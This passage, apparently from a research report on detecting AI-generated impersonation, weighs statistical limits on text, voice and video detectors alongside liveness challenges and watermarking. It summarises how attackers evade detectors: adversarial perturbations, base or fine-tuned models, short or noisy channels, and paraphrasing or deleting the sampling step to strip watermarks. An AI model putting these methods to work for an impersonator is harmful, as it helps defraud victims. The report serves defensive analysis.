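*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) points out that how much text a defender can collect from one source depends on the application. A social media platform may have thousands of posts from a suspicious account, but a fraudster who impersonates an executive may send one email. The Arup fraudsters needed a single video call and some instant messages. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues is therefore correct but helps victims of targeted fraud least.

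### Does the distance go to zero?

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) sets out the usual case for convergence. Training a language model to give high probabilities to human-written text is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how different two sources are, between human text and the model's output. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if training drives the divergence to zero, TV goes to zero too.

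The mathematics is sound, but Ganie doesn't measure how close any model has come to matching human text. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV of 0.1 or less only if the KL divergence for the whole message is at most 0.02. Divergence adds up from word to word, so the limit averages 0.00004 per word for a 500-word message and 0.0005 for a 40-word one. Convergence should therefore come much earlier for short messages than for long ones.

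Some recent results fit this argument, which describes base models, meaning models trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram usually classified text from base models as human, but not text from instruction-trained versions of the same models. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports a test of Pangram 4 on 30 texts from each of several base models. The detector flagged 14 texts from a model with 8 billion parameters, but only three from the model with 27 billion and one from the model with 32 billion, the two largest tested.

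Training a model on a particular kind of writing has a similar effect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), human judges correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a tweet 61% of the time when the AI was an ordinary model. When the model had been fine-tuned on social media posts, they were right 54% of the time, close to guessing.

One argument against convergence is that most people use chatbots, whose makers don't aim for typical human writing. They train the models further to be helpful, clear and polite, and people rate the results on those qualities. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2023 that a good writing assistant should write better than the average person and would be detectable for that reason. Speech generators are probably similar, since their makers want a clean and pleasant voice, while a real phone call has hesitations and background noise.

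Measurements of chatbot text support this. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compares how varied the vocabulary is in texts by people and by four of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini differed more from the human writers than the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that text from language models is easier to compress than human text, meaning it is more repetitive. The models' text also became more compressible as it got longer, while human text did not.

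None of these studies measures TV itself. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers how to estimate TV between two language models, given access to both through their programming interfaces. That approach can't work for a person, because nobody can query a person for the probability of each sentence they might write. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to estimate TV between human and machine text from the frequencies of word sequences. Their figure for the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. The 0.97 is probably much too high, because almost no six-word sequence occurs twice in a sample of 500 articles, so two sets of human articles would also look very different by this measure.

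Tests of detectors give a minimum value for TV, because TV must be at least as large as the gap between a detector's catch rate and its false alarm rate. Similarly, Garland points out that an accuracy of a on a balanced test means TV is at least 2a − 1. In Epoch AI's test on 500-word passages, Pangram caught 90% of the stylistic imitations and flagged no human passages, so TV for that material is about 0.9 or more, allowing for some sampling error. The judges' 54% accuracy on tweets shows only that TV was at least about 0.08. It could be far higher, because people may have missed differences that software could find.

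The total variation distance (TV) was still large in 2026 for chatbot text of several hundred words, and there is little sign that it is falling. It may be much smaller for a short message from a base model or from a model fine-tuned on the victim's writing. An impersonator can use such a model and keep the message short, so the trend in chatbots is a poor guide to what a careful attacker can do.

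### Compression can only remove evidence

Phone networks, messaging apps and social media platforms all compress what people send. If the same process acts on genuine and fake files alike, it can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions. This is the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone with the original file can compress it and run the same test on the result, so any gap a detector could achieve on compressed files was already achievable on the originals.

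How much evidence survives transmission depends on which part of the signal contains it. Suppose that 30% of the clips from a voice generator contain a faint hiss above 4 kHz, that real recordings never do, and that the clips are otherwise indistinguishable from real recordings. The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated clips is then 0.3. If the clips pass through a phone line that carries nothing above 4 kHz, TV falls to 0, and no detector at the receiving end can do better than guessing. A detector on the caller's device, before the line, could still catch 30% of the clones with no false alarms.

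The inequality doesn't apply when only the fakes go through the process. A loudspeaker or an unusual codec then adds its own trace, which may raise TV. Even when the inequality applies, training can still help on compressed files. Teffic-Audio's large gains from training on compressed speech mean that its earlier version had missed evidence that survived the compression.

A detector's own calculations also process the data. When it reduces a recording to a few dozen numbers, or an email to a perplexity score, it can lose some of the difference between genuine and fake but can't add any. As Schnell explains, the one score that keeps everything needed for the best decision is the ratio of an item's probability among genuine items to its probability among fakes.

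### A record of the real person adds evidence

A detector that is given the claimed sender of a message can compare the message with that person's habits. This can reveal a difference that doesn't appear across people in general. Suppose a company has two directors who send equally many emails, and a fraudster's model signs off with "Thanks" half the time, whichever director it imitates.

| Sender | "Thanks" in genuine emails | "Thanks" in the model's emails | TV |
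|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 90% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Director B | 10% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A detector that doesn't see the directors' names can do no better than guess, because half of the genuine emails and half of the fakes use "Thanks". If it has the names and a record of each director's emails, it can flag "Regards" from Director A and "Thanks" from Director B, which catches 50% of the fakes and flags 10% of the genuine emails. In general, adding the name and record never lowers the average total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake emails, because a detector can ignore the extra information.

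A record can also allow for genuine senders who use AI. If the director often drafts emails with a chatbot and the record includes those emails, they count as part of the director's normal writing.

An attacker may have the same record, though. If the attacker's model learns that Director A writes "Thanks" 90% of the time, TV for the sign-off falls to 0 again, and the defender has to find another habit that the model got wrong. The defender keeps an advantage if the record consists mostly of private emails that the attacker hasn't seen.

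For voices, the record helps less, because a good clone already matches it.

### Real detectors can fall far short of the ceiling

Rivera Soto and colleagues show how large the shortfall can be. They ran several detectors on the same Reddit comments, some written by people and some by three open-weight language models. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66, while StyleDetect had 0.97. StyleDetect uses a neural network trained to tell human authors apart by writing style, and it compares each new text with 100 examples from the model it is meant to detect.

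Solving the AUROC bound for TV turns these scores into minimum distances. An AUROC of 0.66 shows that TV is at least 0.18, and an AUROC of 0.97 shows that it is at least 0.76. Someone who had run only the first two detectors might have wrongly concluded that these comments were nearly undetectable. The 100 examples alone don't explain the difference, because another detector that had the same examples but compared texts by meaning instead of style had an AUROC of 0.67.

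The researchers then trained the language models to fool Fast-DetectGPT. Its AUROC fell to 0.35 and Binoculars' fell to 0.34, both worse than guessing, but StyleDetect's stayed at 0.96. The training had removed the clues that one family of detectors used but barely changed the models' style. Only the rewriting model that imitated particular people also evaded StyleDetect.

A detector's failure is therefore poor evidence that detection is impossible. For example, Pangram and GPTZero classify text from base models as human. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to the effects of instruction training than to any lasting property of machine text, so a detector trained on base models might do much better. The size of the improvement depends on TV, which nobody knows.

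### Voices and faces

The bound holds for any two sources, so it covers recordings and videos as much as text. But it doesn't imply that the total variation distance (TV) for voices or faces will fall, or specify when or how fast.

The test results again give minimum distances. Since the equal error rate can't be lower than (1 − TV)/2, TV must be at least 1 minus twice the error rate. The voice detector ARCAS had an error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, so TV there is at least 0.997. On the social media clips of ML-ITW the rate was 11.05%, so TV is at least 0.779. These minimums apply to the collections as tested. If the genuine clips came from different microphones or had different file sizes than the fake ones, some of the distance comes from those differences and would disappear in real use.

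The video detector GenD-PE was also well below the statistical limit before it was retrained. Retraining raised its AUROC on Grok Imagine's videos from 0.67 to 0.97. The test videos were the same both times, so TV was already at least 0.76 when the older version scored only a little better than chance.

A longer video helps a detector less than it seems to, because frames, like sentences, are not independent. A ten-minute call contains thousands of frames, but each is nearly identical to the one before it, and a flaw in how a generator draws teeth will appear in all of them or none. New evidence comes from new events, such as a turn of the head or an answer to an unexpected question. Schnell notes that someone who can choose the questions can change what the two sources produce, and so raise the total variation distance (TV) between them, which is impossible with a finished essay or a posted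 clip. Watermarks also raise TV, by changing what the generator produces.

In some attacks TV is already zero, even without better generators. If an attacker steals a genuine recording of a customer's face check and injects it into the same app, the pictures come from the same source as other genuine checks, so no detector that examines only the pictures can distinguish the attack from a genuine check.

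## What favours the attacker

Total variation distance limits even the best possible detector, but impersonators also have the advantage of making most of the choices. They pick the generator, the moment and the channel, can try again after a failure, and can sometimes practise on the detector first, though each of these advantages has limits.

### The attacker moves last

A detector stays the same after release until its developers update it, and an attacker can use any generator that appears in the meantime. In the DeepSpeak test, a detector missed over a third of the fakes in a version of the dataset made eight months later. Switching generators is also much quicker than updating a detector. According to Hong and colleagues, open-source tools running on one graphics card need between ten minutes and two hours to learn a new voice. BitMind's researchers compared versions of its detector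 that were two to three months apart.

An attacker can also look for the detector's weakest point. For example, someone who knows that BitMind's image detector does much worse on pictures from the Hourglass generator will use that generator every time. Hong and colleagues add that attackers may chain several speech tools together, which would leave a mixture of traces that no training dataset contains.

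All of this depends on the attacker knowing where the detector is weak. A fraudster who can't test fakes against a bank's detector has to guess, and a wrong guess may alert the bank.

The defender can also move last when the fake is a recording that somebody keeps. A platform, newspaper or court can run a newer detector on an old file, and in 2026 the voice detector ARCAS caught fakes that used adversarial filters from 2024. Later detection does not help a company that has already sent the money.

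### One success among many tries

A fraudster can fail many times and still profit from one success. Suppose a detector catches each fake with the same probability, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of n fakes gets through is then:

1 − (catch rate)ⁿ

| Catch rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
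| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The operator can set a stricter threshold to stop the hundredth try, but every genuine customer then faces more false alarms.

In practice, an attacker's tries are not independent. A detector normally gives the same file the same score each time, and fakes from one tool tend to pass or fail together. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) give a sense of how much this matters in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 face detectors that differed in network design, pre-training and training data. They then slightly altered 2,000 fake images to fool one detector at a time, and tested the altered images on all the others.

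An image altered to fool one detector fooled another only 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on the method. But when the researchers tested 60 to 80 altered versions of each image, at least one fooled the target detector 64% of the time. This count leaves out versions made with a detector that shared the target's network design or all of its training data. If the tries had been independent, a success rate of just 5% would have been enough for at least one of 60 versions to work 95% of the time, so some images must have resisted almost every version.

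The 64% figure applies to an attacker who can submit all of those versions to the same check. A login that locks after five failures prevents this. But a lockout only limits tries per account, so a fraudster can move on to the next victim, as the people charged in November 2026 allegedly did with thousands of companies.

### Practising against the detector

Attackers who can study a detector do much better than those who can't. With full access, which anyone can get by downloading an open-source detector, they have the program and its internal settings, and can calculate how a small change to a fake would alter its score. With score-only access, which many commercial services give their customers, they can submit files and see the scores. With no access, they can only practise on other detectors and hope the results carry over. A login system gives them slightly more information than no access,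 because they can see whether it accepted the attempt.

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, showed that attackers can evade a detector much more effectively when they have full access to it. They attacked an image detector that had an AUROC of 0.95 and worked well on images from generators it hadn't been trained on. With full access, they made changes too small to see and cut the AUROC to 0.0005, which means the detector rated nearly every altered fake as less likely to be fake than nearly every genuine picture. With no access, they developed the changes on a weaker detector of their own and still cut the AUROC to 0.22.

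Changing 1% of the pixels by the smallest possible step made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. Misleading a classifier of the same design trained to recognise objects took a distortion more than 16 times larger. This is probably because such detectors rely on very faint patterns, which very faint changes can hide.

Later studies confirm that attackers with full access to a detector can defeat almost any of them, but the studies disagree about how well attacks work without it. The largest study of images is *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the text benchmark of the same name. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tests detectors of deepfake faces. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the last stage of a speech generator so that a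 detector will score its output as genuine. The table compares the results.

| Study | Detectors | Measure | Before the attack | Full access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Farid | 1 for images | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 7 for images | AUROC | 0.73–0.99 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Cui and colleagues | 3 for voices | equal error rate | 0.9–5.8% | 39% | 21% and 38% |
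| Serrano and colleagues | 5 for faces | altered images misjudged | not given | 72–100% | 49–90% |
| Mamede and colleagues | 60 for faces | caught fakes that then passed | 0% | nearly 100% | 7–20% |

Some of these figures overstate the threat. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the genuine pictures as well as the fakes, while an impersonator would alter only the fakes, so the AUROC would probably fall less in practice. Serrano and colleagues' count includes images that the detectors would have misjudged anyway, which Mamede and colleagues left out. Cui and colleagues attacked voice detectors that had trained on fakes from a single generator. They did not compare their results with those from a version of that generator retrained without the detector, so some of the damage may have come from changing the generator.

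Mamede and colleagues' low averages are not very reassuring either, because attacks carried over much better between detectors that started from the same kind of pre-training, by 9 or 21 percentage points depending on the method. Most of the best voice and face detectors now build on a few public models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and CLIP, which attackers can also download. Wang and colleagues also found that the leading ASVspoof 5 entries were becoming similar in basic design. The large models that help detectors with unfamiliar fakes therefore probably also make them easier for outsiders to attack.

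An attack may also fail because it was a poor attack. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports that, in tests on fake singing voices, an older method succeeded 13% of the time against one detector, while a new method averaged 89% across 24 detectors without access to them. Detectors that need no training are not much safer. Some image detectors of this kind check how well part of a known generator can rebuild the picture. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that an attack designed for one version of such a detector also worked on versions built around other generators.

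### What a score gives away

Score-only access is the most realistic case for many commercial products. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose what a speech generator would say and in what style, with the detector's scores as feedback. Every fake was unaltered output from a public generator. The table shows some of the results and names each detector's network design and the way it represents sound.

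| Detector | Training data | Generator | Missed without feedback | Missed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, constant-Q | VoxCelebSpoof | xTTS-v2 | 2% | 96% |
| ViT, constant-Q | ASVspoof 5 | VITS | 17% | 81% |
| ViT, mel | VoxCelebSpoof | Kokoro | 0% | 40% |
| ViT, mel | ASVspoof 5 | VITS | 9% | 12% |
| AST | ASVspoof 5 | xTTS-v2 | 4% | 4% |

The detector in the second row had trained on speech from VITS, the generator that fooled it. Training samples cover only part of what a generator can produce, and the search found speech outside that part.

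Dehdashtian and colleagues tested 24 pairs of detector and generator. Feedback raised the number of pairs in which the detector missed more than half of the fakes from nine to 18. But the first nine failed without any search, so many of these detectors were weak to begin with. The AST detector in the last row held up against two generators and missed 96% of ordinary speech from the third. The researchers didn't test commercial detectors.

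The public evidence on commercial products is thin. Eddoubi and colleagues sent 50 AI-generated images to two paid services, Sightengine and Hive, before and after altering them to fool other detectors. Sightengine caught 33 of the originals and none of the altered ones. Hive caught 30 of the originals and 22 of the altered ones. Neither flagged any of the 50 genuine images. With so few images the exact rates are uncertain, but Sightengine's drop is too large to be chance.

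### Repairing a detector after an attack

Searching for a detector's weaknesses also helps its developers, who can add the fakes this produces to the training data. When Dehdashtian and colleagues did this, one voice detector's error rate on speech from the generator VITS fell from 49.6% to 8.2%, and another's fell from 15.2% to 0.2%. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but they make sense only as error rates.) Adding ordinary VITS output instead lowered the rates only to 29.6% and 5.2%.

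Serrano and colleagues tried the same remedy on face detectors. Altered images had fooled the original detectors 86% of the time when the attacker had full access. Retraining with the most effective attack method lowered this to 16% to 20%, and the detectors still did about as well on unaltered images. On a second collection of faces, retraining made little or no difference, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

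Neither test let the attacker respond to the repair. Serrano and colleagues made the altered images using the original detectors, and Dehdashtian and colleagues tested the repaired detectors on ordinary speech. A real attacker with continued access could start again on the repaired detector. These results show that a detector can recover from a known attack, but not that it would withstand a new one.

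### Choosing the channel

An attacker can choose where and how the victim receives the fake. A caller can claim to be on a bad line or in a noisy street, so the listener expects poor sound. When Hong and colleagues added background noise at one-tenth the power of the speech to their test, their detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Wang and colleagues found that recordings limited to the telephone band were the second hardest for detectors, after those compressed by a neural network.

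A short message also leaves less evidence. If a voice generator makes a telltale click about once every ten seconds, at random moments, a 30-second recording has a 95% chance of containing at least one click, and a three-second recording only a 26% chance. This helps fraudsters who say little and move to text messages, as the Arup fraudsters did.

Training on noisy speech can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise. When Hong and colleagues added realistic noise to their training clips, the error rate fell to 2.55% on noisy speech and also improved slightly on clean speech, to 0.53%.

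Compression and resizing can also undo the fine alterations an attacker makes to fool a detector. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate against detectors built on CLIP from 87–98% to 45–67%, but it did much less to protect detectors of an older design. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels across weakened the attack further, but it also removed most of the content a detector could examine. An attacker can design alterations to survive compression and resizing, though Eddoubi and colleagues expect these to carry over less well to unfamiliar detectors.

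In a presentation attack, where the attacker shows a screen to a camera or plays a loudspeaker into a microphone, the alterations also have to survive being re-recorded. Most of these tests fed files directly to the detector, so they are a better guide to injection attacks and posted clips than to presentation attacks.

### Genuine recordings that look synthetic

Genuine recordings can also carry traces like those that speech generators leave. Some participants in ASVspoof 5 asked the organisers what should count as spoofed speech. The contest counted speech as spoofed if a text-to-speech or voice conversion system had produced it, so a genuine recording remained genuine even after the neural codec Encodec had left such traces in it. Wang and colleagues accept that the distinction is narrowing. They point out that neural speech enhancement, which removes noise from a voice recording, may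 leave similar traces, and say that the definition should evolve.

Other collections define fake speech differently. CodecFake labels speech as fake when a neural codec has regenerated it, even if a real person spoke the words. If a detector is also trained on a collection that labels such speech as real, it gets conflicting labels for much the same processing, and it may end up learning which collection a clip came from.

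Detectors that rely on codec traces can wrongly flag honest callers. Suppose a detector flags every call that contains these traces and 1% of other calls. If one genuine caller in five starts using an app with a neural codec, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 21%. The operator could stop treating the traces as suspicious, but then clones sent through the same app would also pass. The fraudster doesn't need to build anything, because the problem comes from other people's ordinary use of the app.

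Genuine pictures and text also increasingly involve AI. Phone cameras merge several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise and sharpen detail, so a genuine selfie is already partly the work of software. There is little public evidence on how often this causes false alarms in deepfake detectors. The problem is better documented for text, where detectors of AI writing did much worse in Gehring and Paaßen's tests once the researchers allowed students to polish their own essays with AI.

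Detection can still work despite this drift. The best ASVspoof 5 entries that used pre-trained models still separated most genuine speech from fake speech after Encodec processing, so some differences survive. Developers can also add processed genuine recordings to their training data. But any single trace becomes less useful for detection as it starts to appear in genuine recordings.

### Generators improve for other reasons

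Companies improve voice and video generators to sell them for films, advertising, audiobooks and customer service. That market is almost certainly far larger than the market for detectors, and its customers would pay for more natural output even if nobody used it for fraud. A developer who removes a robotic buzz because customers dislike it may remove the clue that a detector depended on.

Cui and colleagues' experiment suggests that making synthetic speech sound better and making it harder to detect are overlapping goals. Training their speech generator to fool a detector also improved its quality in a listening test. A standard measure of the distance between synthetic and genuine speech fell from 31.25 to 22.95, and to 17.81 when they trained against two detectors at once. If the goals overlap, work on speech quality should also remove some of the clues that detectors use. This doesn't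 hold for chatbots, because their makers aren't aiming for typical human writing.

Detector developers also benefit from models that others paid to train for other purposes, such as XLS-R and CLIP. But they can't get a steady supply of new fakes for free.

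## What favours the defender

Impersonators choose which generator to use and when to attack, but the organisation they target runs the login, the phone line and the payment process. It can decide how much evidence a caller has to supply and add checks that don't depend on how a face looks or a voice sounds.

### Collecting more evidence

Detector developers can download a public generator on the day it comes out and train on its output before many criminals have started using it. As Garland notes, anyone can query an AI system to learn what its writing looks like, whereas in an ordinary authorship dispute nobody knows who the other possible writer is. This head start helps most against free tools, such as the three that Hong and colleagues used to clone voices, and doesn't help against private generators.

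Secrecy helps too, because an attack built to fool one detector often fails against another. An operator can make attacks much harder by keeping its detector private, replying only "accepted" or "rejected", and limiting the number of tries. This is harder for a vendor, because a fraudster can buy a subscription. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing the detector.

A detector that runs for a whole call has more evidence than one that checks only the first few seconds, and it is harder to evade. *The Threat of Real Time Deepfakes* (2023) notes that if the check runs only before the call, the attacker can switch between real and fake content. Some systems also compare the caller with a stored record, such as a photo. Even without one, software can save a numerical description of the face from the first clear frame and check whether the face drifts from it during the call, as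 a face swap sometimes does when the head turns.

### Two detectors and the mistakes they share

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of fakes and flag 1% of genuine calls, and that their mistakes are independent. If the operator flags a call when either detector does, a fake gets through only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, but the false alarm rate rises to about 2%. If the operator flags a call only when both detectors do, false alarms fall to 1% × 1% = 0.01%, but 19% of fakes get through.

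Real detectors share some of their mistakes. Suppose half of each detector's misses come from the same fakes, perhaps because neither has trained on a certain new generator. These make up 5% of all fakes and always get past both detectors. Suppose also that half of each detector's false alarms come from the same genuine callers, whose phone app uses a neural codec.

| Mistakes in common | Misses, flag if either does | False alarms, flag if either does | Misses, flag if both do | False alarms, flag if both do |
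|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 19% | 0.01% |
| Half | 5.3% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| All | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

If two detectors share half of their mistakes, the miss rate is five times higher than if their mistakes were independent, and the false alarm rate under the stricter rule is 50 times higher. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot can't bring the miss rate below 5%. An operator could also get part of the gain from combining detectors by lowering the threshold of a single one. Since the "either" rule doubles the false alarms, the fair comparison is with a single detector that also flags 2% of genuine callers.

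NIST found that combining face algorithms from different developers improved results. But many of the best detectors now build on the same few public models, so adding a second product may help little. A detector of synthetic sound and a check on the caller's device probably have much less in common.

People and software might also make different mistakes, though the evidence conflicts. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloned voices on phone calls, found that the errors of people and machines were not strongly correlated, but it cites an earlier study that found similar strengths and weaknesses in both. In the *PITCH* test, people judging alone were 72.6% accurate. People who saw the machine's verdict, and left the decision to it when they were unsure, reached 84.5%, still below the 87.7% the machine achieved alone. When the machine was wrong, its advice led people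 into a mistake in 29.8% of cases.

### Asking the caller to do something

A defender can ask a live caller to turn their head, cover their mouth or whisper. A recording can't respond, but a real-time face swap can, because it copies the movements of the person in front of the attacker's camera. The request helps against a live fake only if it causes a visible or audible error or slows the generator down.

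*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) compared the detection of face swaps while people held still and while they performed random actions. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 in which DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion replaced their face and fed the result to the system through a virtual camera. Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine random actions. The researchers scored the video with an existing detector that had not been trained on either tool. Its AUROC was 0.878 on the still segments and 0.988 on the average over the actions.

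The results for single types of action were less impressive.

| Action | DeepFaceLive (AUROC) | FaceFusion (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With so few volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The volunteers held still for only two seconds, while the actions supplied several times as much video, so some of the jump to 0.988 probably came from pooling more footage. The experiment did not include a longer recording of the volunteers sitting still for comparison.

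FaceFusion's swaps were harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they held still. The researchers had turned on an optional mask that leaves a hand in front of the face unaltered, but they didn't repeat the test without it, so they can't be sure it was the cause. An earlier study found it useful to ask people to cover their faces, but that request may now help the attacker.

Response delay helped to identify the fakes to some extent. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. Average response time alone gave an AUROC of 0.732 per session. Delay was most useful when the user was asked to cover their face, the request for which the image was least informative about FaceFusion. A faster graphics card would reduce the delay, and genuine users with slow connections would also take longer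 to respond.

The complete system, which also required users to finish every action in time, missed two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). These samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were.

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed challenging callers to perform a task that a voice converter would distort. The system also compares the voice before and during the task, so that the caller can't briefly switch the converter off, and checks that the caller did the task. About a year later, Mittal and colleagues reported that a newer converter had made six of the system's nine challenges ineffective.

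They then tested 20 challenges on recordings from 100 people and on 1.6 million clones made from them. The machine's AUROC was 0.56 on ordinary speech, close to guessing, and 0.887 with the ten best challenges. Whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and playing other audio in the background worked especially well. An AUROC of 0.887 would still leave a call centre with many errors, and the voice converters used date from 2024 or earlier.

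Other challenges change the scene and check whether the face changes with it. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, proposed showing a pattern on the caller's screen and looking for its reflection in their eyes, and tested the idea mostly in simulations. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes SFake, which makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs along with the rest of the picture. It was more than 95.2% accurate and took less than five seconds, but it works only if the caller is on a phone that accepts the command.

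Generators are also catching up on lighting and movement. *LuxAvatar* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) animates a head from a single portrait and changes the light on it in real time. To beat a check that flashes the screen, an attacker would still have to measure each flash and pass it to the model almost at once, but the hard part, redrawing a face under new light, now runs live. *LiveAnimate* (2026) animates the whole body from one picture at nearly 20 frames a second, but it needs two data-centre graphics processors, while DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion run on a consumer card. Asking someone to stand up and step back from the camera may therefore stay useful against ordinary fraudsters until such models run on cheaper hardware.

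A list of challenges needs the same upkeep as a detector. It has the small advantage that the operator can change it overnight, without first collecting a few thousand fakes, but somebody still has to test which challenges expose the tools fraudsters currently use.

### Watermarks in text

A detector can look for a pattern that the generator's maker added deliberately, rather than for traces the generator leaves by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains how this works for a chatbot. At each step, a language model has a list of plausible next words, and a random number normally determines the choice. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well. When the text is watermarked, a secret key and the previous few words determine the choice instead. Anyone who has the key can then check how often the words in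 a text match the choices the key would have favoured.

In the simplest text watermark, a key splits the candidate words into a favoured and an unfavoured half at every step, and the model picks favoured words more often. The split changes with the preceding words, so no particular word is favoured throughout the text. Anthropic's version builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and replaces only the source of the randomness, so the model never picks a word that it couldn't have picked without the watermark.

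Suppose people use a favoured word half the time and a watermarked model does so 70% of the time. The table shows how many fakes the test would catch if each word were an independent choice.

| Words with a free choice | Favoured words, no watermark | Favoured words, watermark | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 28 | 58% | 1% |
| 200 | 100 | 140 | nearly 100% | 84% |

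If emails were 200 words long, a company could check every one it receives for a watermark and almost never accuse anyone wrongly. The great attraction of watermarks is that the false alarm rate follows from the arithmetic of the test and doesn't depend on whose writing resembles an AI's. At 40 words, the test is nearly useless at the strict threshold, and the model has fewer than 40 free choices because it can't vary names, amounts and account numbers. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, as saying that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts, with the cutoff set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most payment requests are shorter than 150 words.

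A mark also doesn't identify an impostor. If a finance director writes an email in Cantonese and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the director's grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. The company that receives the email may have no way to check for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's watermark detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media and fact-checkers, and for businesses that have to check their own Claude output. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code likewise limits less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free text, to specialists.

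### Watermarks in sound and pictures

Audio and images have far more room for a watermark than text does. A generator can shift thousands of the numbers that encode a few seconds of speech by amounts too small to hear, and repeat the pattern so that a short excerpt still contains it. Words can't be altered imperceptibly in this way. But text keeps its watermark when someone copies it, while a watermark in audio or an image has to survive compression, resizing and sometimes being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

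A watermark in a voice is also stronger evidence of impersonation than one in an email, because plenty of honest people send text that a chatbot helped to write, but few honest callers speak to their bank through a voice generator. Ordinary phone apps can leave traces of a neural codec in a genuine call, but they won't add a company's secret watermark.

### Removing the mark

Light editing leaves most of a text watermark in place, but Anthropic acknowledges that rewriting every word removes it. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that repeatedly running marked text through a paraphrasing model gradually removes the watermark. They also showed that an attacker can learn enough about some watermarks to forge them, and so could make a genuine statement look machine-written.

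*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, published the same year, proves that an attacker can remove any kind of watermark under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original, and to make small random changes that often preserve quality. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random pick from all the good answers, and the original mark survives only by chance. For text, a weaker language model without a watermark can do both tasks. The proof doesn't show that removal is quick or cheap, and many fraudsters wouldn't bother, so a watermark can still catch careless ones.

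A fraudster can avoid the problem by using a generator whose weights anyone can download. The program adds a text watermark as it picks each word, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete that step. Anthropic also warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings that control word choice. Developers of open image and voice models can try to train a mark into the model, but users can train the model further, which may weaken the mark.

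Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text. The rule has applied to new generative systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies that don't comply with the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

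These rules should push casual impersonators away from the big commercial services or make them easier to catch. They will do little to stop fraudsters who use an old open voice model, because those people already ignore much more serious laws.

### Signed records of origin

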